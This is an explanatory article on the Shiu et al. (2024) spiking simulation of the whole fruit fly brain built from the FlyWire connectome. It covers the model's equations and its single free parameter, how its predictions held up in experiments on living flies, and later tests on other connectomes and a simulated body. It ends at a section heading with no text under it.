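# The Shiu et al. spiking model of the whole fruit fly brain

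## How the model turns a wiring diagram into a running simulation

The Shiu et al. model is a computer simulation of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) took a map of which neurons connect to which, gave every neuron the same two equations, and then switched on chosen sensory neurons to see which others would fire. Without training the network on any task, they used it to identify neurons that drive feeding and antennal grooming, and 91% of the 164 predictions they could check agreed with experiments.

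A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. At rest, the inside of the cell has a negative voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage, and the neuron fires a spike if the voltage reaches a threshold. The spike travels along the cell's output branch to its synapses, the junctions where the neuron releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) onto the next cell. Depending on the neurotransmitter, this either excites the next cell, pushing it towards firing, or inhibits it, holding it back. One neuron often makes many synapses onto another, and their number gives a rough idea of how strongly the first acts on the second.

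A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. This model's connectome comes from FlyWire, a project of Mala Murthy's and Sebastian Seung's laboratories at Princeton University. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how the map was made from electron microscope images of thin slices through the brain of one adult female fly. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and other software located the synapses. Fly laboratories, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers then corrected the tracing by hand, which took 33 person-years according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. It includes the suboesophageal zone, the region that handles taste and the mouthparts, which an earlier map of part of the fly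 brain mostly lacked.

Nobody can work out a brain's activity from its wiring diagram alone. A single fly neuron may connect to hundreds of others, some neurons excite their targets while others inhibit them, and many paths form loops. Whether a signal gets from one end of a path to the other depends on quantities missing from the diagram. Mineault lists the current that each synapse passes, its delay and the electrical properties of each cell. To run a simulation, modelers have to find these values elsewhere or assume them.

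*A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier simulation, Flysim, with 20,089 neurons and 1,044,020 synapses. Huang, Wang and colleagues had to guess the synapses from a library of light-microscope images, each showing one neuron from a different fly. They warped the images into one standard brain and assumed a connection wherever enough of one neuron's output branches came within 13 micrometres of another's input branches. On 442 neurons with known anatomy, this rule found 71% of the true connections and added false ones in 5.8% of the cases where none existed. Flysim simulated only the resting brain, with no stimulus and no behaviour to compare against.

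### From synapse counts to weights

Shiu and colleagues used all 127,400 proofread neurons in release 630 of FlyWire. Other descriptions of the model often give about 139,000 because they rely on a later release, 783. For instance, Asis (2026) simulated 139,248 neurons in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, the optic lobes (the brain's visual regions) were about 80% complete in release 630, and most of the missing cells were photoreceptors.

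Each connection from one neuron to another gets a single number, its weight:

weight = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 mV

The number of synapses comes from the connectome. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model for a specialised chip. They merged synapses that share a source and a target, which reduced roughly 50 million synapses to about 15 million connections. Most connections have fewer than 100 synapses, and a significant fraction have just one. The strongest excitatory connection has 1,897. Asis points out that the released model keeps every connection, including those with a single synapse.

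The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites and −1 if it inhibits. A trained classifier can predict a synapse's transmitter from its appearance in electron microscope images, which do not label transmitters. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if the likeliest transmitter was GABA or glutamate at more than half of its output sites, and as excitatory otherwise. The excitatory neurons therefore include those that release acetylcholine, the fly brain's most common transmitter, and those that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. Across the whole FlyWire volume, the predictions are about 55% acetylcholine, 24% glutamate, 14% GABA and 7% for the other three, so about 38% of neurons are inhibitory.

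How to model glutamate is debatable because it can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and researchers cannot yet tell which it does at each connection across a whole brain. Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory everywhere, in line with recordings from the fly's olfactory system.

### The equations

Every neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. It sums its inputs, leaks back towards rest, and fires a spike when it reaches a threshold. Its state at any moment is a pair of numbers: *v*, the voltage, and *g*, the input still acting on it from recent spikes, also in millivolts. They follow two differential equations:

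dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / τₘ

dg/dt = −g / τₛ

Here v₀ is the resting voltage, and τₘ and τₛ are time constants that set how fast the voltage and the input change. With no input, *g* is zero and the voltage drifts back to rest, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every 20 ms. With input, the voltage drifts towards v₀ + *g*. But *g* fades four times faster than the voltage moves, so a single input pushes the voltage only briefly.

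Spikes enter through an update rule. When a neuron fires, each neuron downstream of it receives, 1.8 ms later,

g ← g + w

where *w* is the weight of the connection, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. When a neuron's voltage passes −45 mV, it fires. Its voltage goes back to −52 mV, its *g* goes back to zero, and it stays unresponsive for 2.2 ms.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
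| Resting voltage, also the reset voltage after a spike | −52 mV | Earlier model of the fly's heading circuit |
| Threshold | −45 mV | Same model |
| Membrane time constant, τₘ | 20 ms | Same model (resistance × capacitance) |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | Same model and a later fly simulation |
| Synaptic decay time, τₛ | 5 ms | Model of smell in the fly larva |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms | Earlier study of transmitter release |
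| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV | Free parameter |

### How many synapses it takes to fire a neuron

The 0.275 mV is easy to misread. It is the amount that one synapse adds to *g*, and the voltage itself rises by much less, because *g* fades before the voltage can catch up. Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through N excitatory synapses. Solving the two equations gives the rise in voltage t milliseconds after the spike arrives:

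rise = N × 0.275 mV × ⅓ × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The rise peaks about 9 ms after the spike arrives, at roughly 0.158 × N × 0.275 mV, where N is the number of synapses in the connection. One synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 mV. Threshold is 7 mV above rest, so about 160 synapses have to act at once to make the neuron fire. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the same equations on a different connectome and give the same figure in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Since most connections have fewer than 100 synapses, one spike from one neuron usually doesn't make the next neuron fire. Several input neurons have to fire within a few milliseconds of each other, or one has to fire repeatedly.

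Steady firing needs far fewer synapses, because each new spike arrives before the effect of the last has gone. If the sending neuron fires at 100 Hz (100 spikes a second), the average value of *g* in the target is

N × 0.275 mV × 100 per second × 0.005 seconds = N × 0.1375 mV

For the average voltage to sit at threshold, the average synaptic input has to equal 7 mV. This takes about 51 excitatory synapses active at 100 Hz, 25 at 200 Hz, or 102 at 50 Hz. In each case the neuron receives roughly 5,100 excitatory synaptic events a second, whichever neurons they come from, and each inhibitory event cancels one of them. Because the input arrives as separate events, the voltage fluctuates around its average, and a target can start firing somewhat below these numbers.

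### What happens in a run

Every neuron starts a run at −52 mV. None fires on its own, so all activity begins with the cells that the experimenter drives. In a feeding experiment, these are taste receptor neurons, which respond to sugar, water, bitter or other tastes. Each one receives Poisson input, meaning random, independent events at a fixed average rate. Each event forces the neuron to spike. In the version by Minnick and colleagues, for example, an event adds 68.75 mV to the voltage, nearly ten times the distance to threshold. The spikes reach the next neurons 1.8 ms later, and some of those collect enough input to fire and spread the activity further.

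Activity does not spread far through the simulated brain. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar receptors at 10 Hz, only 45 of the 127,400 neurons fired, and at 200 Hz only 455 did.

Because the input is random, Shiu and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times, for one simulated second each, and averaged the results into a firing rate for every neuron. For feeding, they mostly tracked MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis (its extendable mouthpart). Feeding suits the model well because the taste receptors' inputs and the motor neurons both lie within the FlyWire images. The model is poorly suited to walking because the commands leave the brain through descending neurons and go to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the dataset lacks. Shiu and colleagues warn that the absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right,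 so they look at broad differences over a range of input rates, such as whether MN9 fires less as bitter input increases.

Each one-second trial of sugar input took about five minutes on one processor thread, so 30 trials took two and a half hours. Both software and hardware have improved on that speed. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) cites whole-brain fly models that ran 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time in Brian 2, the simulator that Shiu and colleagues used. Ye also ran a larger network of 166,700 neurons, covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord, in real time on a single chip.

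Shiu and colleagues tested neurons in the model by activating or silencing them. To test whether activating a neuron was sufficient to make MN9 fire, they drove it with Poisson input, as they had the taste receptors. To test whether the neuron was necessary, they silenced it by deleting all of its outgoing connections, drove the taste receptors again, and compared MN9's firing with an intact run. They did both for the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar. In the silencing runs, they used eight sugar rates from 50 to 120 Hz and counted a neuron as required if silencing it cut MN9's firing to 80% or less of normal at any of those rates.

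### The one free parameter

The model has one free parameter, a number that the modellers set themselves because neither the connectome nor earlier measurements supply it. This parameter is the 0.275 mV per synapse, which Shiu and colleagues chose so that driving the sugar receptors at 100 Hz made MN9 fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

Shiu and colleagues set the constant that scales the connection weights using the feeding circuit, so MN9's firing in response to sugar is partly built into the model and should not be counted as a discovery. But the constant multiplies all 15 million weights by the same amount, so it cannot favour one route from the taste receptors to MN9 over another. The synapse counts and the signs of the connections determine which neurons carry the signal. The grooming circuit is a better test of the wiring because the constant was not readjusted for it.

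The model has only one free parameter, or adjustable number, which is very few for its size. Shiu and colleagues contrast their model with a network built on fly wiring and trained to perform a task, which had 734. The model also depends on decisions that this count leaves out, such as treating glutamate as inhibitory.

The model also leaves out much of the fly's biology. All neurons are identical apart from their connections, and all of them spike, although some real fly neurons do not. Neurons have no shape, so a synapse has the same effect wherever it sits on the cell. Excitatory and inhibitory synapses are equally strong. The model omits gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, because researchers cannot identify them in the FlyWire images. It also omits neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling by neuropeptides or dopamine that changes how neurons respond,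 so it cannot represent hunger, thirst or other internal states. Connection weights never change, so the model cannot learn. No neuron fires spontaneously, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input does not affect its firing. The model covers only the brain, without the nerve cord or body.

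## What experiments on living flies confirmed and contradicted

### The feeding circuit

A hungry fly extends its proboscis when sugar touches its legs or the tip of the proboscis. In the model, activating the sugar receptors on one side of the head makes the proboscis motor neurons MN6, MN8, MN9 and MN11 fire. Earlier recordings had shown MN9 and MN11 responding to sugar in living flies. MN9's response is weak evidence by itself, because Shiu and colleagues had calibrated the model on it. However, the MN9 opposite the activated receptors fires more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food that touches one leg. This difference is better evidence, because the calibration could not have produced it.

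Earlier work, much of it from the same laboratory, had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis when activated. All ten responded to sugar in the model. This is unlikely to be chance, because sugar activates so few of the simulated neurons. Eight of the ten also made MN9 fire when activated on their own.

The model did less well at predicting which neurons the fly needs to respond normally to sugar. Living flies need five of the ten types, and simulated silencing identified three of them. Silencing a fourth in the model lowered MN9's firing by a statistically significant amount, but less than the 20% cut-off Shiu and colleagues had set.

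In their simulation, Shiu and colleagues found 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could drive MN9, and 14 of these were also required. Silencing a single neuron mattered most when the sugar input was weak, because other routes to MN9 made up for the loss when the input was stronger. A prediction that a neuron is necessary therefore depends on the strength of the stimulus, and nobody knows exactly which simulated firing rate corresponds to a given drop of sugar water.

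### A screen of 106 cell types

For a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used a library of genetically modified fly lines, each of which lets researchers target one type of neuron in the suboesophageal zone. These neurons carried a channel protein that makes them fire under red light, a technique called optogenetic activation. Two groups of researchers separately searched FlyWire for the library's 138 cell types, and the team kept the 106 on which both clearly agreed.

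The experimenters tested ten flies per line without knowing which line they were testing. If any fly moved its proboscis, they bred a second batch and checked whether those flies lifted the rostrum, the segment that MN9 controls. In the model, they drove each cell type at 50 Hz and counted any MN9 firing as a positive result.

| | Flies lifted the rostrum | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model: MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
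| Model: MN9 stays silent | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But most types in the screen do not move the rostrum, so predicting "no" for every type would have been correct for 92 of them, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are much stronger evidence. Ten of the 11 types it predicted would move the rostrum did so, whereas 11 types drawn at random would include only one or two that do, on average. The model missed four of the 14 types that move the rostrum. The result also depends somewhat on how strongly the experimenters activate the simulated cells. At 200 Hz, the model produced five more false positives.

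The model was bound to predict "no" for every inhibitory cell type in the screen, because the simulated brain is silent at rest and an inhibitory neuron activated on its own cannot set off activity anywhere.

### Phantom, Tentacular and Usnea

This limitation probably explains two of the misses. Phantom and Tentacular are both inhibitory according to the transmitter predictions, yet activating either one makes a real fly extend its proboscis.

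Shiu and colleagues suggest a mechanism for Phantom, which they present as speculation. Phantom connects strongly to another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which connects to Roundup. Roundup acts directly on the motor neurons, and silencing it reduced simulated MN9 firing more than silencing any other neuron that acts directly on them. If Scapula is normally active in a living fly and inhibits Roundup, then Phantom can lift that inhibition by silencing Scapula. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so activating Phantom changes nothing. The same explanation would apply to any circuit that works by lifting a constant inhibition, however accurate the wiring diagram.

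The model failed in a different way on Usnea. Activating Usnea makes flies extend the proboscis and silencing it impairs their response to sugar, but the model predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model omits. They tested this by reducing the activity of the gene *Amontillado* in Usnea alone, because cells need the enzyme it encodes to process neuropeptides. The flies then behaved much as they do when Usnea is silenced, so Usnea's effect on feeding probably depends on a neuropeptide. Usnea also synapses directly onto the sugar and water receptors and may adjust how strongly they respond.

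### Combining tastes

In the model, adding bitter input to sugar input reduced the firing of MN6 and MN9. This agrees with what biologists already knew, that bitter substances suppress proboscis extension. Some of the model's other predictions about combined tastes were for results that nobody knew in advance.

Unexpectedly, taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e inhibited MN9 in the model. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, among other things, and earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to it. When Shiu and colleagues activated the real neurons with light while offering flies a weak sugar solution (50 mM sucrose), fewer flies extended the proboscis. The model also predicted that bitter input would shut MN9 off even against strong sugar, while Ir94e input would not. Experiments with 1 M sucrose confirmed this. Activating the bitter neurons still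 stopped the flies from feeding, but activating the Ir94e neurons did not. Both predictions, however, rely on treating glutamate as inhibitory.

Guillemin, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result by experiment in *Taste cells expressing Ionotropic Receptor 94e reciprocally impact feeding and egg laying*. They found that activating these neurons mildly suppresses feeding and increases egg laying, and that amino acids, especially glutamate, stimulate the neurons. A simulation that tracks only MN9 could have revealed the effect on feeding but not the one on egg laying.

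The model predicted that sugar and water would activate many of the same neurons. When Shiu and colleagues set each input to the level that made MN9 fire at 40 Hz, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. With bitter and Ir94e inputs just strong enough to suppress MN9, sugar shared only two neurons with bitter and 30 with Ir94e.

They tested the water pathway by silencing neurons in thirsty flies and offering them water:

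- **Predicted to be required:** five of six neurons were. The exception was G2N-1.
- **Predicted not to be required:** four of five were not. The exception was Usnea.

The model was therefore right about nine of the 11 neurons. Unlike the large screen, this test had nearly equal numbers of each answer, so always giving the same answer would have scored six at best. Random guessing would do at least this well about 3% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck, although the sample is small.

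The model predicted that two neurons, Fudog and Zorro, would respond to water. Shiu and colleagues also used calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron is active, and found that both did. Zorro is the better test because they had already used Fudog's known responses to help confirm which receptors detect water.

The overlap between the sugar and water pathways also suggested that the sugar receptors might contribute to the response to water, although earlier work had implicated only the water receptors. Silencing the sugar receptors did make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. Silencing the water receptors reduced consumption of 50 mM sucrose, but this result is harder to interpret because those receptors also respond to sucrose at that concentration.

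### Antennal grooming

Shiu and colleagues ran the grooming tests without recalibrating the model. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, the fly cleans them with its front legs. Neurons in Johnston's organ, a sense organ in the antenna, detect the movement and excite two types of interneuron, aBN1 and aBN2. These excite the descending neurons aDN1 and aDN2, which carry the command to the nerve cord. Earlier experiments had shown that activating any of these four types makes a fly groom. In these tests, the model's output is the firing of the descending neurons rather than a leg movement.

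When Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of the antennal neurons in the model, all four known types (aBN1, aBN2, aDN1 and aDN2) responded. They then tested which of the 300 most active neurons could drive aDN1. Apart from aDN1 itself, only aBN1, aDN2 and two others did, and those two made it fire at less than 2 Hz. Silencing aBN1, aDN2 or one descending member of the aBN2 class cut aDN1's firing by more than 20%, and no other neuron except aDN1 itself had that effect. The search started from only the sensory and descending neurons, and it led to a few cells that biologists had already found by experiment. The match is weakest for aBN2, which did not strongly drive aDN1 in the model.

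The most impressive grooming result is that, of two groups of antennal neurons in the full simulation, JO-CE excited aBN1 strongly and JO-F did not. Calcium imaging in living flies gave the same result. Someone reading the wiring diagram would probably expect both groups to excite aBN1, because both connect to it directly, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78. In the model, those 78 synapses would by themselves be enough to make aBN1 fire steadily once the JO-F neurons reached about 65 Hz.

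In the model, JO-F neurons don't activate aBN1 because of inhibition along a second route. They also excite three neurons that connect to aBN1 and appear to be inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three in the simulation, JO-F could activate aBN1. They had not tested this step in flies.

Activating JO-F neurons still makes real flies groom, possibly because their signals bypass aBN1. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in which JO-F neurons connect to aBN2 and aDN2 but the other antennal groups do not.

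### What the 91% figure measures

Shiu and colleagues counted 164 predictions that they could compare with experiments, and 91% agreed. The screen supplied 106 of them. Without it, accuracy falls to 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58. Using the always-"no" rule for the screen and the model for everything else would still give a combined score of about 86%. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how much the model adds. The water experiments, the JO-F result and the model's ten correct picks out of 11 in the screen are better guides.

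Most of the scored outcomes were yes or no: whether a neuron responds to a taste, whether activating it moves the proboscis, whether the fly needs it. The thresholds were fairly generous. In the screen, any MN9 firing counted as a prediction that the rostrum would lift. In the sugar-silencing runs, a positive prediction required a large enough effect at only one of the eight input rates. The score does not measure whether the model correctly predicts firing rates, spike timing, or how vigorously a fly feeds.

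The 164 predictions also differ in how hard they were to get right. *Connectomes*, a review of how biologists use wiring diagrams (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), distinguishes using a connectome to make sense of existing findings from using it to generate predictions for later experiments. The ten known feeding types belong to the first group because their roles were public before the model existed. The Ir94e and JO-F results belong to the second and deserve more weight. All the predictions concern feeding or grooming, two circuits with short paths from sensation to output and good genetic tools, so the 91% figure cannot be extended to vision, navigation or memory.

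### Halting and reward

Later tests applied the model to other circuits. Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024) used it to study how a fly stops walking in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*. The study was published on the same day as the original paper and shares six authors with it, including Shiu, so it is not a fully independent check.

Sapkal and colleagues identified three types of neuron that make flies halt, which they named Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake. They activated these together with neurons that make flies walk, including P9, which drives forward walking with turning. Adding Foxglove stopped the forward movement but left the flies turning on the spot, while adding Bluebell mostly stopped the turning as well. The halting and walking neurons have no direct connections in the connectome, so the team ran the same combinations in the model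 to find where their effects converged.

In the simulations, Foxglove inhibited the descending neuron oDN1 when P9 was active, and the descending neuron BDN2 when another walking neuron, BPN, was active. Sapkal and colleagues then made fly lines that target these two cells. Activating either one made stationary flies walk. Silencing BDN2 slowed walking flies, but silencing oDN1 did not, so oDN1 may matter only in some situations.

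The model also predicted that sugar would activate Foxglove strongly and Bluebell weakly, and Sapkal and colleagues saw this in living flies. When they silenced Foxglove in hungry flies and let them choose between plain and sugared paper, the flies no longer stayed on the sugar.

The clearest mismatch involved Brake. Activating it in a real fly stops every kind of walking the team tested, but in the model it only weakly inhibited BDN2 when BPN drove the walking. The likely reason is that Brake also acts in the nerve cord, which the model lacks. Sapkal and colleagues tested for this nerve cord effect in decapitated flies, which still walk backwards when experimenters activate a particular descending neuron. Activating Brake at the same time kept the flies still.

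Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons*, ran the same kind of model on a wiring diagram of a male fly's nerve cord. Their simulations predicted that a group of eight ascending neurons affects the giant fibres, the pair of descending neurons that trigger an escape jump. Activating the group with light made the giant fibres more excitable. This supports the general method but does not test Shiu and colleagues' model of the brain.

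In *From perception to valence*, Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), from a separate laboratory, tested the model's predictions about reward. They studied a pair of neurons called fox, which they had found by screening for cells whose activation flies seek out. They simulated sugar input over a range of firing rates and synaptic weights, and tracked the dopamine neurons that help flies learn to associate an odour with a reward. Silencing fox in the model almost completely stopped those dopamine neurons from firing at every setting. Of the 11 pairs of neurons that could carry the signal onwards from fox, one, CB0233, also blocked the response when silenced on its own.

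Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. Activating fox excited the dopamine neurons, and blocking either fox or CB0233 impaired the learning that activating the sweet receptors normally produces. Christie and colleagues had discovered fox without the model, but the simulation gave them a reason to test CB0233.

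## What computer experiments show about the simplifications

Tests on living flies show which of the model's predictions hold. Researchers change one part of the model and rerun the simulation to find out which parts those predictions depend on.

### Shuffled weights and changed parameters

Shiu and colleagues first checked that the real wiring matters. They shuffled the connection weights, which kept the mix of strong and weak connections but changed where they were. With the sugar receptors firing at 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every run on the real connectome and in only one of 100 runs with shuffled weights.

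They then varied the assumed strength of the synapses and scored each version on the same 164 predictions. When they made all synapses weaker or stronger, they adjusted the sensory input to compensate.

| Change to the model | Same prediction as the original model | Agreement with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% |
| All synapses 30% weaker | 90% | 85% |
| All synapses 30% stronger | 95% | 88% |
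| Inhibition 50% weaker | 95% | 88% |
| Inhibition 50% stronger | 96% | 89% |

The model doesn't depend on one exact value, but the percentages overstate its robustness. A fall from 91% to 85% means about 25 wrong predictions instead of 15, and the many easy negatives in the screen raise every score. With synapses 30% weaker, the water receptors also lost much of their ability to drive MN9. Each test changed all the neurons by the same rule, so none shows what happens when neurons differ from one another, as real ones do.

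The assumption about glutamate matters much more. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory, bitter and Ir94e input no longer inhibited MN9, and the false positive rate in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Bitter tastes suppress feeding in real flies, so these results favour treating glutamate as inhibitory in the taste circuit. They provide little evidence about the rest of the brain, where roughly a quarter of neurons release glutamate.

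### The same parameters on another fly's connectome

Minnick and colleagues kept every parameter, including the 0.275 mV per synapse, but replaced the connectome with BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), a map of a different female fly's brain and ventral nerve cord. The resulting network has 172,433 neurons.

They tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and wrote down the criteria for success before running anything. To pass, a pathway had to affect its target, lose most of that effect on a rewired connectome, and meet a criterion based on what the real fly does. Seven passed:

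- sugar exciting MN9, and bitter suppressing that response
- one type of visual neuron that detects looming objects exciting the giant fibres, both alone and together with a second type
- two types of steering neuron, DNa02 and PFL3, acting on the leg motor neurons
- a grooming neuron, DNg12, acting on the front legs.

Four others met only part of the test or needed a change to the model, and four failed. The two steering passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test required more leg activity on the side of the activated neuron. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, but real flies turn towards it.

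Whether a pathway could drive its target neuron depended largely on how much of the target's input it supplied. Every tested pathway that supplied at least 2% of an identified neuron's input synapses could drive that neuron at some stimulation rate, while the seven that supplied 0.03% or less never did. Almost no tested pathways fell between these values, so the cut-off is approximate.

The percentage cut-off probably reflects the number of active synapses. In a silent network, a neuron's other inputs do nothing, so only the active synapses matter. About 51 synapses firing at 100 Hz bring a neuron to threshold, and 51 is about 2% of the inputs to a neuron with 2,500 synapses. The MN9 neuron on each side of the brain has about 2,300 input synapses. A neuron with far more or far fewer inputs should have a different percentage cut-off.

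The taste circuit worked only weakly on BANC. Sugar input at 100 Hz, which drives MN9 strongly in the original model, had no effect on MN9, and 200 Hz made it fire at only 1.9 spikes a second. Water input did not make MN9 fire. Bitter and Ir94e input still suppressed the sugar response, although Minnick and colleagues had predicted that the bitter suppression would fail.

The most likely reason for the weak response is that Shiu's team calibrated the weight per synapse on FlyWire. The BANC network has 35.7 million synapses against FlyWire's 54.5 million, even though it also covers the nerve cord, and the BANC team warns that its software misses some kinds of connection. Detecting fewer synapses has the same effect as making them weaker, which had already impaired the water pathway in the original model. If this is right, modellers need to recalibrate the weight per synapse for each new connectome.

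### What the omissions cost

Leaving out gap junctions disabled the simulated escape circuit. In a living fly, the giant fibre excites the motor neuron for the jump through both gap junctions and chemical synapses. BANC records only the chemical synapses, 13 across both sides of the body, which make up 0.5% of the motor neurons' input. The simulated motor neurons therefore did not fire when the giant fibres did. Minnick and colleagues then added one connection by hand on each side. It started to work at a strength equal to 104 synapses, and at 208 the motor neuron fired once for every spike in the giant fibre. The missing connection therefore explains the failure, although the modellers had to choose its strength themselves.

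The model simulates steering poorly because its neurons are silent at rest. When DNa02 fires on one side of a walking fly, the legs on that side take shorter strides and the fly turns that way. This probably requires the leg motor neurons to fire less, which they can't do in the model because they are already silent (the same problem as with Phantom in the feeding circuit). When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input at 2 Hz, activating DNa02 reduced leg activity on its own side, as in the fly, though the effect narrowly missed the threshold they had set in advance. A related neuron, DNa01, passed that threshold when they activated it on the left.

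However, the same 2 Hz background input cut MN9's response to sugar from 1.9 to 0.35 spikes per second, which is too low to pass the test, so adding background activity is not a simple fix.

The simulation was least accurate for smell. Odour receptors send signals to the antennal lobe, the fly's first smell centre. Projection neurons carry them on to the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body, where flies form odour memories. In a real fly, an odour activates only 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells, which helps keep odours distinct. In the simulation, an odour activated 68%, and two different odours shared 90% of their most active cells. The activity also continued after the odour had gone.

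Minnick and colleagues traced the problem to 105 local neurons in the antennal lobe that release acetylcholine. In the model, these neurons excite the projection neurons, which excite them in return, so the activity sustains itself. In real flies, much of this excitation passes through gap junctions, and inhibition outweighs it between different odour channels. When the team reduced these local neurons' output to 15% of its original strength, a typical odour activated about 7% of Kenyon cells.

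A wrong transmitter prediction added to the excess activity. The classifier labels the APL neuron as excitatory, but in living flies it inhibits Kenyon cells. Correcting the label reduced the share of active Kenyon cells only to 42%, so the loop is the bigger problem. The 15% is also fitted, since the team chose the largest value that gave a realistic response. With that change, the model of the smell circuit no longer depends only on wiring and borrowed parameters.

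### Finding odours in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues also connected the network, without the smell correction, to NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation of a fly's body. Twenty simulated flies, identical except for their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources, most of them in arenas with walls. On average they reached 95% of the sources. With rewired connectomes they reached 18%, and a random walk at the same speed reached 7%.

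This rewired control is stricter than the 2024 shuffle. Shuffling the weights preserves only their overall distribution, so a neuron with thousands of strong output synapses may end up with weak ones. The simulation could then fail because individual neurons have become much stronger or weaker, regardless of their targets. Minnick and colleagues kept the number, strength and sign of each neuron's outgoing connections, and the number of its incoming connections, but chose new targets at random. The rewired fly's failure therefore has more to do with which neurons connect to which.

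The 95% still says less about the brain than it seems to, because the researchers wrote the rules that link brain and body:

- **Senses to brain:** odour strength at each side of the head sets the firing rate of the receptors on that side, and dark areas in the upper part of each eye's view drive the looming detectors.
- **Brain to legs:** the body model supplies the walking rhythm, and the leg motor neurons set the size of each leg's movements.
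- **Turning:** a formula compares the odour on the left and right and works out which way to turn. The brain contributes one number, the balance between mushroom body output neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. This sets how strongly the fly turns, and whether towards the odour or away from it.

Another experiment shows that the brain has to contribute little under these rules. In an arena with three sources, flies with the mushroom body disabled reached none. When a constant replaced the missing signal, the flies reached all three. The same change raised the average for the rewired flies from 0.10 sources to 2.55. In the intact flies, the mushroom body's output was also almost the same in every run.

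The real wiring carries activity from the odour receptors to the mushroom body's output neurons, and random rewiring mostly breaks that route. But the formula steers the fly towards the odour, and Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the connectome computes the turn.

Another of their tests does not depend on the turning formula. They recorded the leg commands from successful runs, then replayed them with the fly's starting direction rotated by 30 degrees and the brain's output ignored. The fly reached 2% of the odour sources in these replays, compared with 94% when it started from the same rotated direction with its brain and senses working. This shows that the flies were correcting their course as they went, not just following paths that happened to lead to the odour.

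### Adding learning

Asis let one class of synapse in the FlyWire model change with experience, but first tested the altered model on 13 results from the original paper. It reproduced eight fully and three partly, and failed to reproduce two. This version left out every connection with fewer than five synapses and reversed the sign of 44 neurons. Losing the weak connections probably explains one failure, because it weakened the response to faint sugar input. The other failure remains unexplained. Asis also ran five of the 13 tests with the original connections and signs, and four passed. The fifth fell outside its tolerance, but by no more than the normal variation between runs.

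The learning rule changes only the synapses from the Kenyon cells to the mushroom body's output neurons, where real flies store odour memories. When dopamine arrives with an odour, the rule weakens each of these synapses in proportion to its Kenyon cell's firing. The model has no pain sensors, so Asis delivered "punishment" by stimulating 12 dopamine neurons directly.

After 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the response of the approach-promoting output neurons to that odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 Hz. The study's measure of avoidance changed about an eighth as much for an odour presented without punishment, and little changed when the learning rule was switched off. The trained model then learned a second odour about 85% as strongly as an untrained one, while keeping 88% of what it had learned about the first.

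Asis had to make several changes by hand to get this far. Asis found the same fault in the antennal lobe, where the local neurons made the responses to all odours nearly the same. Reversing the sign of 44 local neurons separated the responses but left only 0.7% of Kenyon cells active, so Asis multiplied the weights from the projection neurons to the Kenyon cells by eight. Multiplying by six instead roughly halved the learning. Restoring the weak connections more than doubled the learning and changed which output neurons took part.

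Asis argues that, given these changes, the connectome explains why learning stayed specific to the punished odour. This is true only in a limited sense, because the changes were meant to keep odours apart and the test used two odours that share few Kenyon cells. Still, separate groups using different connectomes found the same fault in the same place, which suggests that it comes from the chemical-only model of the antennal lobe rather than a coding error.

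The fault also affects simulated learning. Minnick and colleagues added a similar rule to their network and found that, without the smell correction, simulated flies came to avoid an odour even if the reinforcement signal had arrived with no odour present. Their Kenyon cells were firing all the time, so the rule weakened the synapses whether or not there was an odour. With the correction, only flies that had received the odour and the signal together avoided the odour.

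### A disputed route from sugar to reward

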